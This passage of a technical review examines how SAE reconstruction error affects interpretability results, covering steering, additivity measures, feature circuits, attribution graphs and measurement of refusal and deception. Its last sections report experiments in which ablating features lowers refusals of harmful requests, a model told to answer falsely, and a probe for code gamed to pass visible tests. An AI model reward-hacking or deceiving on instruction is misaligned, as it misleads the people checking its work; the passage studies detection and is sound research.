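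with α = 2 or −2. They then compared 72 steered answers per feature with unsteered ones.

They give two reasons for preferring steering to ablation. An SAE may split one concept among several features, so ablating one leaves the others in place. The model may also recover the same information from other tokens. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they associated with it. Steering adds the feature's direction, which doesn't require removing every other source of the same information.

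However, steering can show that a direction is able to produce a behaviour without showing that it did so on a particular prompt. In the earlier threshold example, neither part can cause a refusal alone when the threshold is 1.5. If a researcher doubles the features' signal from 1 to 2, the model refuses without the error, so the features look sufficient even though they aren't at their natural strength. Steering can also produce a behaviour through a feature that was inactive on the original prompt. The failed ablations are inconclusive too, because they could be explained either by redundancy or by the model not using those features.

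Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that steering is off-distribution, and their control shows how easily it produces effects. They kept a feature only if a language model judged that steering had a consistent effect on at least 10 of 12 answers in at least two groups of answers. Of 50 random directions per layer, 36 passed this test at layer 9, 30 at layer 17 and 20 at layer 22. The kind of effect distinguished features from random directions better than the presence of an effect did. Most random directions had effects too inconsistent to classify, and none made the model adopt traits of its assistant character, whereas some features did.

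Ablating a group of possible carriers together, at every relevant token, would give better evidence about what the model used. Hoang and colleagues did part of this by removing up to 22 features at once from the last token.

A researcher could vary the amount of error by passing ĥ + te to the later layers, with t between 0 and 1. Steering along a fixed direction isn't possible, because the error's direction changes from token to token. In the threshold example, raising t would change nothing in the OR case, but in the AND case the model would start to refuse once t exceeded 0.5. This test would show how the readout depends on the error when the features are present, but not what the error does without them.

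### SAE Additivity Residuals

The experiments by Ma and colleagues measure how well the separate effects of SAE features predict their joint effect. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token. They kept a subset S of these features and removed the others:

h(S) = h − (the sum of fᵢdᵢ over the removed features)

Ma and colleagues then ran the later layers and recorded the readout g(S). They sampled 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets of sixteen features for each prompt, using 256 to fit models of g and the other 128 to test them.

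A first-order model has a constant and one number for each feature, and predicts g(S) by adding up the numbers for the features in S. A second-order model also has a number for each pair, which it adds when S contains both features. The SAE Additivity Residual, SAR_r, is the share of the variation in g that the best model of order r leaves unexplained:

SAR_r = (mean squared error of the best order-r model) / Var(g)

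If SAR₁ is 0.05, separate effects explain 95% of the variation between subsets.

Ma and colleagues prove that this residual consists entirely of interactions among more than r features, provided that each feature stays in the subset independently with the same probability p. Let Δ_B be the interaction within a group B of features. For a pair, it is the same four-run difference as I, with the other features either kept or removed. Then

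SAR_r = Σ [p(1 − p)]^|B| × (E[Δ_B])² / Var(g)

The sum runs over all groups B with more than r features, |B| is the number of features in B, and E averages over subsets of the other features. Independent sampling is necessary because it makes the terms for different groups uncorrelated, so their variances add. The experiments mainly used p = 1/2.

With only two parts and p = 1/2, the formula reduces to

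SAR₁ = (I²/16) / Var(g)

SAR₁ is 1/3 for both the OR gate and the AND gate. In the earlier loss examples, it is 21% for the complements but only 3.6% for the substitutes. Yet in the substitutes example, the error's share is 38% when it is added first and 6% when it is added last. SAR₁ is low there because the features' large effect accounts for most of the variance, so a low SAR₁ does not guarantee that the smaller part's share is unambiguous.

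The main comparison tested Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B on six behaviours each, such as copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject and recalling a fact. Across these 18 settings, SAR₁ on the median prompt ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so separate effects explained over 90% of the variation on that prompt in every setting.

To test whether the features themselves were responsible, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 contributions with rotated mixtures that had the same sum and covered the same directions. The original features had a lower median SAR₁ in all 18 settings. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the medians were 0.022 for the features and 0.120 for the mixtures. For number comparison in the same model, the medians were almost equal, at 0.065 and 0.066. Removing a mixture can strengthen some features or reverse their sign, so less natural activations in the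 rotated runs may explain part of the original features' advantage.

Adding pairwise terms improved predictions in all 18 settings. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual readouts on the test subsets rose from 0.978 to 0.996. Second-order models also beat models that used the same number of randomly chosen three-feature terms, so the improvement did not come merely from having more terms.

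SAR₁ usually fell with depth. For name copying in Mistral-7B, it fell from 0.177 at layer 8 to 0.020 at layer 24. Rotated mixtures showed a similar trend, so SAR₁ probably falls partly because fewer layers remain to combine the effects. Removing only half of each contribution also lowered SAR₁ in eight of nine settings, which fits the formula linking interactions to the size of the change.

Feature effects did not combine more predictably on prompts that the SAEs reconstructed better. Across six SAEs for one layer of Gemma-3 1B, the unexplained variance on a prompt was almost uncorrelated with how often the first-order model got the direction of a joint effect wrong (−0.11 to −0.01). SAR₁ correlated more strongly with how often this happened (0.27 to 0.43).

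Interactions mattered more when Ma and colleagues steered Llama-3.1 8B. They added combinations of 16 published feature directions, each at a different layer, and measured accuracy on 1,400 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On held-out combinations, pairwise terms raised the rank correlation from 0.587 to 0.779 and lowered the unexplained share of variation from 0.642 to 0.389. The effect varied by subject, with the correlation rising from 0.317 to 0.713 in chemistry but falling from 0.506 to 0.416 in law. It also fell in three of the other 12 subjects. Each subject had only 100 questions, so some of these differences may be noise.

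### Adding the error as a part

When Ma and colleagues removed features, they kept the reconstruction error and all unselected features fixed, so keeping all 16 selected features gave back the real activation. The results therefore describe interactions among features while the error is present. SAR₁ could be low even if the features and the error interact strongly, and nobody has yet measured that interaction in this way.

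The same design could measure it if the error became a seventeenth part. For each subset S, a researcher would run the model with and without the error and calculate

D(S) = g(S with error) − g(S without error)

If the error doesn't interact with the 16 features, D(S) is the same for every subset. D(S) shrinks as more features are present if the error and the features are redundant, and grows if they are synergistic. When each part is present half the time, interactions between the error and the features contribute Var(D)/4 to the variance of g. In the substitutes example, D is 3 without the features and 0.5 with them, so Var(D)/4 is 0.39, the same as I²/16.

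Using 384 subsets would take 768 runs per prompt. The researcher should report D in logits as well as the share of variance, because an error much larger than any single feature could dominate the total variance. The unselected features would be present in every run, so D(S) would never measure the effect of the error alone unless the researcher made those features an eighteenth part. The model might also recover the missing information from the errors at other tokens, so the researcher would have to remove those errors too.

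Dropping the error could also change the features' effects simply by disturbing the activation. To check this, the researcher could repeat the experiment, this time keeping the error and adding the difference between two unrelated activations, scaled to the error's length. If D(S) varied just as much, its variation in the original experiment would be weak evidence that the error and the features carry related information.

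## Error nodes in circuits and attribution graphs

Most of the experiments described so far changed an activation at one layer. A circuit covers many layers and consists of the model components, and the connections between them, that account for a behaviour. If the components are features, the circuit would leave out whatever the dictionaries miss, so researchers add error nodes, which hold the error terms, to the graph of the model's computation.

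### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs at every layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They rewrote each of these activations as its reconstruction plus its error, then ran the rest of the model. This leaves the output unchanged but makes the feature strengths fᵢ and the error e separate variables. At each site and token position, the graph has a node for each feature, which holds a single number, and one node for the error, which holds a vector.

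To measure a node's importance, Marks and colleagues used pairs of prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and the readout m = log P("are") − log P("is"). The indirect effect of a node with value a is

IE = m(first prompt, with a set to a′) − m(first prompt)

where a′ is the node's value on the second prompt. For tasks without paired prompts, a′ is zero.

Running the model again for every node would take too long. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects from one gradient:

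IE ≈ ∇ₐm · (a′ − a)

This estimate is poor when the readout is strongly curved. If m = a², a = 0 and a′ = 2, the true effect is 4, but the gradient at a is zero, so the estimate is also zero. Integrated gradients average the gradient over ten points between a and a′, which gives an estimate of 4.4. Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching was accurate for most features and errors but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so they used integrated gradients.

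Marks and colleagues hold e constant when they calculate the features' gradients. Otherwise, since e = h − ĥ, any increase in a feature's strength would raise ĥ and lower e by the same amount, and the feature would appear to have no effect. They then pass the gradient of the rebuilt activation straight back to the original one, so that the calculation still attributes effects to earlier nodes.

Attribution patching also hides interactions between features and error. If g is the gradient of m with respect to h, the estimate is g·dᵢ(fᵢ′ − fᵢ) for a feature and g·(e′ − e) for the error. These always add up to g·(h′ − h), the estimate for the whole activation, however strongly the features and error interact in the real model. Integrated gradients include interactions but divide them among the nodes. If all the nodes at a site move together from a to a′, a product of two parts that both start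 at zero is split equally between them, as it would be with Shapley values.

A circuit C consists of the nodes whose estimated effects exceed a threshold. Its faithfulness is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the average readout when every node outside C has its mean value, m(∅) is the readout when all nodes have their mean values, and M is the full model. If C contains all the features and no errors, faithfulness has the same form as loss recovered, which measures the features' share when they are added first. Faithfulness therefore depends just as much on what replaces the missing nodes. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a circuit preserved 33% of a model's predictions when everything else was replaced with zeros, but only 3% when everything else was replaced with values from other inputs. Zeros also delete components that oppose the prediction, which makes the circuit look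 better than it is.

### Removing the error nodes

Marks and colleagues tested circuits for subject–verb agreement, the choice between forms such as "has" and "have", in Pythia-70M and later in Gemma-2-2B. They used Gemma Scope SAEs for the Gemma model. Feature circuits with about 100 nodes explained most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and circuits with about 500 did so in Gemma-2-2B. Circuits of individual neurons needed around 1,500 and 50,000 nodes, respectively, to explain half of the performance. The comparison favours the feature circuits because each error node counts as one node but contains a whole vector.

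Removing the attention and MLP error nodes from circuits did limited damage. Removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the model, and adding more features could not make up for it. The quality of the separate SAEs for Pythia-70M partly explains the difference.

| SAEs trained on | Variance explained | Rise in loss when one SAE replaces its activation |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 85–96% | 0.24–0.58 |
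| MLP outputs | 85–99% | 0.06–0.15 |
| Attention outputs | 83–92% | 0.01–0.05 |

The three groups explain similar shares of variance, but the residual stream SAEs do far more damage. The residual stream carries everything that earlier layers have passed on, whereas an attention or MLP output is only one addition to it. By the usual measure, each residual stream SAE recovered 92 to 97% of the loss. Good scores for individual layers therefore don't guarantee that a model will work when the errors are left out of all of them.

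Marks and colleagues also found that removing only a few of a circuit's most important features eliminated the model's performance on the task, even when every error node stayed in place. For this behaviour, removing either the main features or the residual stream errors does severe damage, even though the other is still in place. One likely cause is that features and errors form chains across layers. If an error at one layer helps to compute a feature at the next, removing either one stops the signal.

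High faithfulness, like high loss recovered, doesn't rule out redundancy. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) gives the example of a model with two identical circuits. A researcher who finds only one of them would measure full faithfulness and miss the other.

That study tests whether the circuit is missing parts by removing the same set of components from the circuit and from the full model, then comparing the results. For its circuit in GPT-2 Small, the differences were small for most of the sets tested. But a search designed to find bad cases produced a difference of 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's original preference for the right name.

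### A closer look at subject–verb agreement

A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, studied what the residual stream errors contribute in Gemma-2-2B, using sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls". The most important errors were at the last token, "hate", and attribution patching estimated their effects well.

The team first found that the faithfulness score is unreliable when the full model only slightly prefers the right verb, because the denominator is then close to zero. For example, if m(M) = 0.5, m(∅) = 0.4 and m(C) = 1, faithfulness is 0.6/0.1 = 6. The team kept only prompts on which the model's preference exceeded 4, which left 16,433 of 50,538. For a circuit of about 1,000 nodes, average faithfulness then fell from 0.833 to 0.526. This average is still a poor summary, because the circuit worked well on roughly half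 of the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

On the filtered prompts, the team set the residual stream errors at the last token to their means, except in the final two layers, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. The team then kept the errors ablated but restored about 25 of the most important features around layers 18 and 19 to their values in the intact model. This raised faithfulness to roughly 0.75–0.85.

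Removing the errors lowered faithfulness by 0.87, and restoring these 25 features raised it by about 0.62 to 0.72, or 71 to 83% of the loss. Most of the damage therefore passed through features that the SAEs had learned. But the restored values came from a run in which the errors were present, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could compute those features without the errors. The features also have a large influence on the verb, so restoring them might repair many other kinds of damage equally well. A useful control would be to ablate earlier features until faithfulness fell to 0.13, then restore the same 25.

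Of several possible explanations, the team preferred the one that the model computes some features over several layers. Each layer contributes a piece, and the residual stream SAEs detect the feature only when all the pieces are present. Until then, the pieces are part of the error. The team had predicted that restoring a single layer 18 feature for plural subjects would repair all the damage. It didn't, so the simplest version of this explanation is wrong, but a version with many such features could still be right.

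A simpler explanation is that the errors contain ordinary features missing from the dictionaries. The team doubted this because about 12 SAEs in a row would have to miss the same features, even though verb agreement is very common. This objection seems weak because the residual stream passes most of its content from layer to layer, so one missing feature would appear in many successive errors. That would also explain the strong connections the team saw between error nodes. Engels and colleagues found that larger and smaller SAEs for one layer tend to fail on the same tokens, so SAEs trained in the same way may well miss the same features.

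If the errors held only redundant copies of features that the SAEs learned, removing the errors should do little harm. The fall to 0.13 is strong evidence against this, but errors in neighbouring layers may still duplicate one another. Removing errors from a few adjacent early layers left faithfulness mostly between 0.8 and 1, while removing those in layers 11 to 18 lowered it to about 0.3.

Removing the errors may simply create off-distribution activations that later layers can't process. One researcher suggested to the team that they test this by separating linear from nonlinear error. The team replied that the errors carry specific information, because replacing an error with the one from the paired prompt shifts the model towards the other verb form. Off-distribution damage alone would not do this, but it could still account for part of the fall to 0.13. The verb information could also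 be the remainder of a feature that the SAE has learned but reconstructs at the wrong strength. The experiments do not distinguish this from a missing feature or an unfinished computation.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use transcoders instead of SAEs. Their cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at each layer and predicts the MLP outputs. A feature that reads from one layer can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained these transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

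Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder's predictions gives a replacement model, which has no error terms and is the closest this method comes to running the model on features alone. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model built from the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher for ordinary text.

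To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model that reproduces the original model's output exactly. They record the original model's attention patterns and normalisation denominators and keep both fixed. They also correct each predicted MLP output by adding an error term, which is the true output minus the prediction.

An attribution graph shows how the parts of this local model affect one another. It has nodes for input tokens, active features, errors and possible output tokens. The weight of the edge from a feature s to a feature t is

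A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the strength of s and w(s→t) is the total weight of the direct paths between them. With attention and normalisation fixed, these weights add up to the input that t receives before its activation threshold.

In an attribution graph, error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. The local model treats each error as a constant calculated for the prompt, rather than computing it from earlier nodes, so researchers can trace its effects but not its causes. Sparse feature circuits do have edges into error nodes, because they treat an error as a function of earlier activations. These edges can show which features change an error, although the error itself remains unlabelled.

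### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues summarise how much of a graph depends on errors with two scores, both based on influence. They take the absolute value of every edge and divide each node's incoming edges by their sum, so that they add up to 1. If A now stands for the matrix of these fractions, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

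where I is the identity matrix. A path's strength is the product of its edges, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths from it to the output.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives concise definitions of the scores:

- **Replacement score:** the fraction of paths from input tokens to the output that pass only through features. With paths weighted by strength, this equals the input tokens' total influence on the output.
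- **Completeness score:** the fraction of each node's incoming edges that come from features or input tokens rather than errors, averaged over nodes with weights proportional to their influence on the output.

In an example graph, an input token, a feature and an error node lead to an output. The token adds 3 to the feature's strength and the error node adds 1, so the feature's strength is 4. The feature then adds 8 to the output and the error node subtracts 2, so the output is 6.

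| Target | From the token | From the feature | From the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 3/4 = 0.75 | – | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Output | 0 | 8/10 = 0.8 | 2/10 = 0.2 |

The only path from the token to the output goes through the feature. The strength of that path is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60, which is the replacement score. The other 0.40 is the error's influence, of which 0.2 is direct and 0.2 goes through the feature.

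For completeness, the output has weight 1 and gets 0.8 of its input from the feature. The feature has weight 0.8 and gets 0.75 of its input from the token. The score is

(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.8) = 0.78

Completeness is higher because the edge from the feature to the output counts towards it, even though part of the feature's input comes from the error.

We can't tell from either score what would happen without the error. If we remove it, the feature's input falls from 4 to 3. If the feature's threshold is 2, its strength also falls to 3 and it sends 6 to the output instead of 8. The output remains 6, so an error with 40% of the influence has no net effect. If the threshold is 3.5, the feature switches off and the output falls to 0. The graph and both scores are the same for either threshold. A replacement score of 0.60 therefore doesn't mean that features carry 60% of the behaviour.

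Ameisen and colleagues report these scores for one example prompt, using transcoders with 10 million features for the 18-layer model:

| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The 39% listed earlier as influence through error nodes matches 1 − 0.61, so it appears to describe this one graph rather than an average. Across a larger set of prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found that switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other choice of method, while adding features gave diminishing returns.

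Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders differ much more in replacement score than in completeness score, probably because their paths differ in length. On one prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. If each step avoids errors with a probability equal to the completeness score, a path of average length avoids them with probability 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 for the per-layer ones. These values are close to the reported replacement scores, although the path lengths and scores come from different prompts.

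People usually read a pruned graph, which explains less than the full one. Ameisen and colleagues count everything that pruning removes as error. For a prompt about an acronym, the lightly pruned graph had 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, while the graph pruned at the default setting had 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70.

### Does a high score mean an explained computation?

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) points out that a graph of the original MLPs, with every neuron as a node, has a replacement score of 1. Nothing is approximated, so there are no errors for a path to go through. But such a graph contains a huge number of active neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated things. The score measures how little the graph leaves in error nodes, not how well anyone understands the other nodes, so it is informative only alongside the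 number of active features and some measure of how interpretable they are.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with the MLP's own neurons, keeping only the most active neurons at each token. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. The neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than the transcoders. Yet with a trained linear correction to the neurons' output, the model's predictions were closer to the original's, as measured by KL divergence, than they were with transcoders. Some of what transcoders reconstruct is therefore unimportant for the model's predictions.

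*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* also found that a dictionary can have better graph scores but worse reconstruction. It compared three dictionary designs on 300 conversations, and the one with the best completeness and replacement scores had a slightly larger per-token reconstruction error than a standard SAE (0.167 compared with 0.162).

The feature nodes themselves may be partly arbitrary. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features closely match single neurons. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, features that reappeared in a second training run produced 29.6% of all activations with a dictionary of 32,000 features, and 13.7% with a million. Most of the reappearing features matched neurons. Features that did not reappear agreed less well with how the MLP responds to small changes in its input. A path through such a feature counts fully towards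 the replacement score, even if another training run would have produced a different path. But transcoders do better than neurons on specific concepts. For pairs of adjacent words, the best transcoder feature was most active on the intended pair in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons.

Close agreement between outputs is similarly limited as evidence, because a replacement model can produce the same outputs as the original through different computations. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement model for a 0.6-billion-parameter language model chose the same next token as the original in 98.7% of cases. It concludes that poor decomposition cannot explain why a certain kind of circuit was missing, but the agreement alone does not establish this.

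A one-week research project demonstrated this with a toy network that computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. The first layer of the network computes the two XORs, and the second combines them. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features were ever active. Its first-layer features recognised whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. An attribution graph built from this transcoder would have no error, so it would score 1 for both replacement and completeness, yet it would omit the second step of the computation.

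The researchers attribute the cross-layer transcoder's shortcuts to the sparsity penalty. The penalty rises less when an already active feature also writes to a later layer than when a new feature activates there. For example, if one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers, the combined length is √2, or about 1.41, whereas the lengths for two separate features would add up to 2. Shortcuts also shorten paths, and shorter paths tend to raise the replacement score. Some of the cross-layer transcoder's advantage over per-layer ones could therefore come from skipping steps that the model performs.

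The evidence from real models is less direct. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the output came from the first two layers. Because the true circuits are unknown, nobody can tell how much of this is skipping and how much is legitimate merging of repeated steps. Ameisen and colleagues also acknowledge that cross-layer transcoders may skip steps. On a prompt about Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders produced a path of seven similar features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at the first layer.

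Responding to the toy example, one commenter argued that such differences matter only if they lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the network on inputs other than true and false. One of the researchers answered that two different algorithms can agree on every input, so correct predictions don't prove the steps are the same. Another commenter had tried penalising each layer's output vectors separately in transcoders for Qwen 3 models, and saw little change in how active features were distributed over layers. This casts some doubt on whether the penalty is the main cause, or at least on whether changing it in this way helps.

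Attribution graphs can also miss a computation even when the transcoder is accurate, because they keep attention patterns fixed. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction comes from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. Neither score measures this omission, because it involves no error node.

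Interventions test more directly whether a graph describes the original model. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the resulting changes in other features and those the graph predicted. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the directions of the two responses agreed fairly well, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably in later layers.

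## Refusal and deception: what has been measured

The readout in a circuit or an attribution graph is usually a logit or a probability, which varies continuously. Refusal is a yes-or-no outcome, and estimates based on it of how much each part of the activation contributes can be badly wrong.

Suppose a model refuses when a + b exceeds a threshold, where a = 3 is the refusal signal from the features and b = 1 is the signal from the error. If either part is removed, its signal becomes 0.

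| Parts present | a + b | Refuses at threshold 2.5? | Refuses at threshold 3.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | No | No |
| Error only | 1 | No | No |
| Features only | 3 | Yes | No |
| Both | 4 | Yes | Yes |

Removing the error lowers the underlying score from 4 to 3, or by 25%. With a threshold of 2.5, the model still refuses, so the error's share when added last is 0%. With a threshold of 3.5, the model stops refusing, so the share is 100%.

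Averaging over many prompts doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the threshold is 3.5 and the error adds 1 on every prompt. If a is spread evenly between 2 and 6, removing the error lowers the refusal rate from 87.5% to 62.5%. If a is spread evenly between 4 and 8, it stays at 100%. The change in the refusal rate depends on both the strength of the error's signal and how many prompts lie close to the threshold.

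Researchers should therefore report the underlying score beside the rate. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) makes the same argument about sentences in which a model chooses between two names. An intervention that halves the difference between the names' logits has a significant effect, even if it changes almost none of the answers.

*Steering to Say No* (2026) measures refusal as the log-odds that the answer's first token is a refusal word, such as "Sorry". *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability that the answer begins with "I can't". This measure covered about 88% of the refusals in a labelled set of 11,000 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but a refused prompt scores higher than an answered one in only about 76% of comparisons.

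A refusal score based on the first token can't replace the refusal rate, because an answer that opens like a refusal may not end as one. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) changed the activations of Qwen3-1.7B on factual questions the model otherwise answered wrongly. The intervention could make every answer open like a refusal, but only about a third were refusals. Forcing the opening words without changing the activations gave the same proportion. The first-token score would have overstated the effect about threefold.

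A lower refusal rate can also have two different causes. The model may have become less willing to refuse anything, or it may have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates them with two formulas from signal detection theory:

separation = z(p_harmful) − z(p_harmless)

threshold = −½ [z(p_harmful) + z(p_harmless)]

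Here p_harmful and p_harmless are the shares of harmful and harmless requests that the model refuses, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose the intact model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, which gives a separation of 2.56 and a threshold of 0. Suppose also that removing the error lowers refusals of harmful requests to 69%. If refusals of harmless requests fall to 2%, the separation barely changes, at 2.55, but the threshold rises to 0.78, so the error had been making the model more likely to refuse both kinds of request. If refusals of harmless requests instead rise to 31%, the threshold stays at 0 but the separation falls to 0.99, so the error had been helping the model tell the two kinds apart.

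### Refusal in Gemma-2-9B-IT

The most direct evidence on SAE features and refusal comes from Khindkar and Povarova, who removed two sets of 250 features at layer 20. One set contained the features whose average strength rose most on harmful requests compared with ordinary questions. The other was the earlier set for questions about the model itself.

| Features removed | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused | Ordinary questions refused |
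|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Set for harmful requests | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| Set for questions about the model | 95% | 35% | 0% |
| Random features | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Each set mattered mainly for its own kind of refusal, so dividing "refusal" as a whole between features and error would average over at least two behaviours. The results can't show whether the threshold or the separation changed, because the refusal rate for ordinary questions was already 0%.

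The size of the drop also depends on how refusals are counted. After the first set was removed, the phrase-matching classifier found refusals in 55% of the answers to harmful requests, while a language model judge classed 70% as formal refusals and another 5% as deflections. The compliance score rose by 0.85 on its five-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 1.50, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

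The remaining 55% cannot simply be attributed to the error. Some refusals could have been kept going by features outside the chosen set, since the SAE has about 16,000 in total. Later layers could also have compensated through self-repair. Because the readout is yes-or-no, removing the features may also have weakened the refusal signal on every prompt but brought it below the threshold on only some of them.

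If the ablation left out the error e at layer 20, as its description suggests, the remaining refusals can't be due to that error. The runs with random features removed would then be close to reconstruction runs, and their refusal rate of 100% would mean that the error's share when added last is about zero. This would still be weak evidence that the error is unimportant. With 20 prompts, seeing no lost refusals is compatible with a true fall of up to about 14 percentage points, and the refusal rate can stay at 100% even if the underlying score falls a lot.

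In another test, the chosen features were seldom enough on their own to cause a refusal. Khindkar and Povarova fixed each set of features at its average strength for its own category while the model answered 50 ordinary questions. The model refused 8 questions with one set and 7 with the other, compared with none in 150 trials with random features. A refusal usually requires something else as well, which could be other features, the error or the content of the request.

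The labels explain less than the ablation results might suggest. Only three of the 15 features most elevated on harmful requests had labels directly about harm. Others had labels about programming, biology procedures or the style of the text. The effect of ablation also depends on the layer, since removing 250 such features at layer 9 raised compliance with harmful requests by only 0.05.

In a stress test, *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) found information relevant to refusals in the reconstruction error.

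How much refusal information ends up in the error depends on the SAE as well as on the model. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* shows this with the refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. Since h = ĥ + e on every prompt, this direction r is also an exact sum,

r = r̂ + r_e

where r̂ is the difference between the average reconstructions and r_e is the difference between the average errors. The experiment compared two SAEs for the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one trained on web text and the other on conversations. On conversations, they explained 75% and 81% of the variance respectively, which is a modest gap. But the reconstruction from the conversation-trained SAE was much closer to the refusal direction. More than 32 features of the web-trained SAE were necessary to approximate the direction better than a single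 feature of the conversation-trained one did.

Both SAEs were applied to the same language model, so part of what counts as error for one counts as features for the other. The comparison used one small model and one SAE of each kind. Both SAEs also had a penalty on feature strengths, so shrinkage may account for some of r_e.

### Deception on instruction

Deception is harder to measure than refusal because a model can give a false answer without deceiving anyone. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that deceptive outputs alone don't identify a deceptive mechanism. Even if researchers find a mechanism, the behaviour isn't evidence that the model has an objective of its own when the prompt or training already supplies the objective. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiments, the prompt supplied the objective by telling Gemma-2-9B-IT to answer incorrectly.

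Longer lists show the same mismatch between the features that the truth probe reads and those to which the True/False margin M is most sensitive. The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features and 22 of their top 200, an overlap that is small but well above chance.

The 27% flip rate for shared features, which rank high on both lists, is the highest across several set sizes. The gap between shared and probe-only features was much smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Removing shared features then flipped 12.2% of the answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%, compared with 27% and 6% before.

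Removing more features did not always flip more answers. The flip rate rose to 31% with 96 of the 126 features common to both lists removed, then fell to 10% with all 126 removed. The lower-ranked features had been pushing M the other way, so removing them cancelled part of the earlier effect. A researcher therefore can't assume that removing the largest set gives an upper limit on the features' total effect.

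Removing 16 shared features changed some of the model's answers but did not make it more honest. On 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These figures imply that about 74 of the 90 changes replaced a correct answer with the incorrect one the prompt had asked for.

More answers flipped from "True" to "False" than the reverse, partly because the model originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, despite the instruction. The removal flipped 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones. M seems to measure a general preference for the word "True" as well as anything specific to deception.

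None of these experiments measured the effect of the error, because Tiwari and colleagues left e in place whenever they removed features. They came closest when they removed the probe's whole direction from h, which also removed the part of e along that direction. This flipped 18.1% of the answers, compared with 12.1% for removing 16 shared features. The difference doesn't measure the error's effect, because other features also have components along the probe's direction and the effects need not add up. Removing 16 features selected by both alignment and activity flipped 17.6%, almost as many as removing the whole direction.

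Tiwari and colleagues measured a direct split between features and error for a different kind of deception. They used a published probe for Qwen3-8B that detects code written to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. Because the probe is linear, with weights w, its margin splits exactly into a contribution from the reconstruction (w·ĥ) and one from the error (w·e). Of the margin of 3.84, the reconstruction supplied 1.00 (26%) and the error supplied 2.84 (74%). Removing the 50 features most important for reproducing the margin changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions when its input was the reconstruction, but only 2.1% when its input was the full activation.

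This is a large share for the error, but it was measured on a probe's score rather than on the model's behaviour. The probe may use information in e that the model never uses when it writes the code. Still, the result shows that studying features alone can miss most of the signal a deception detector uses.

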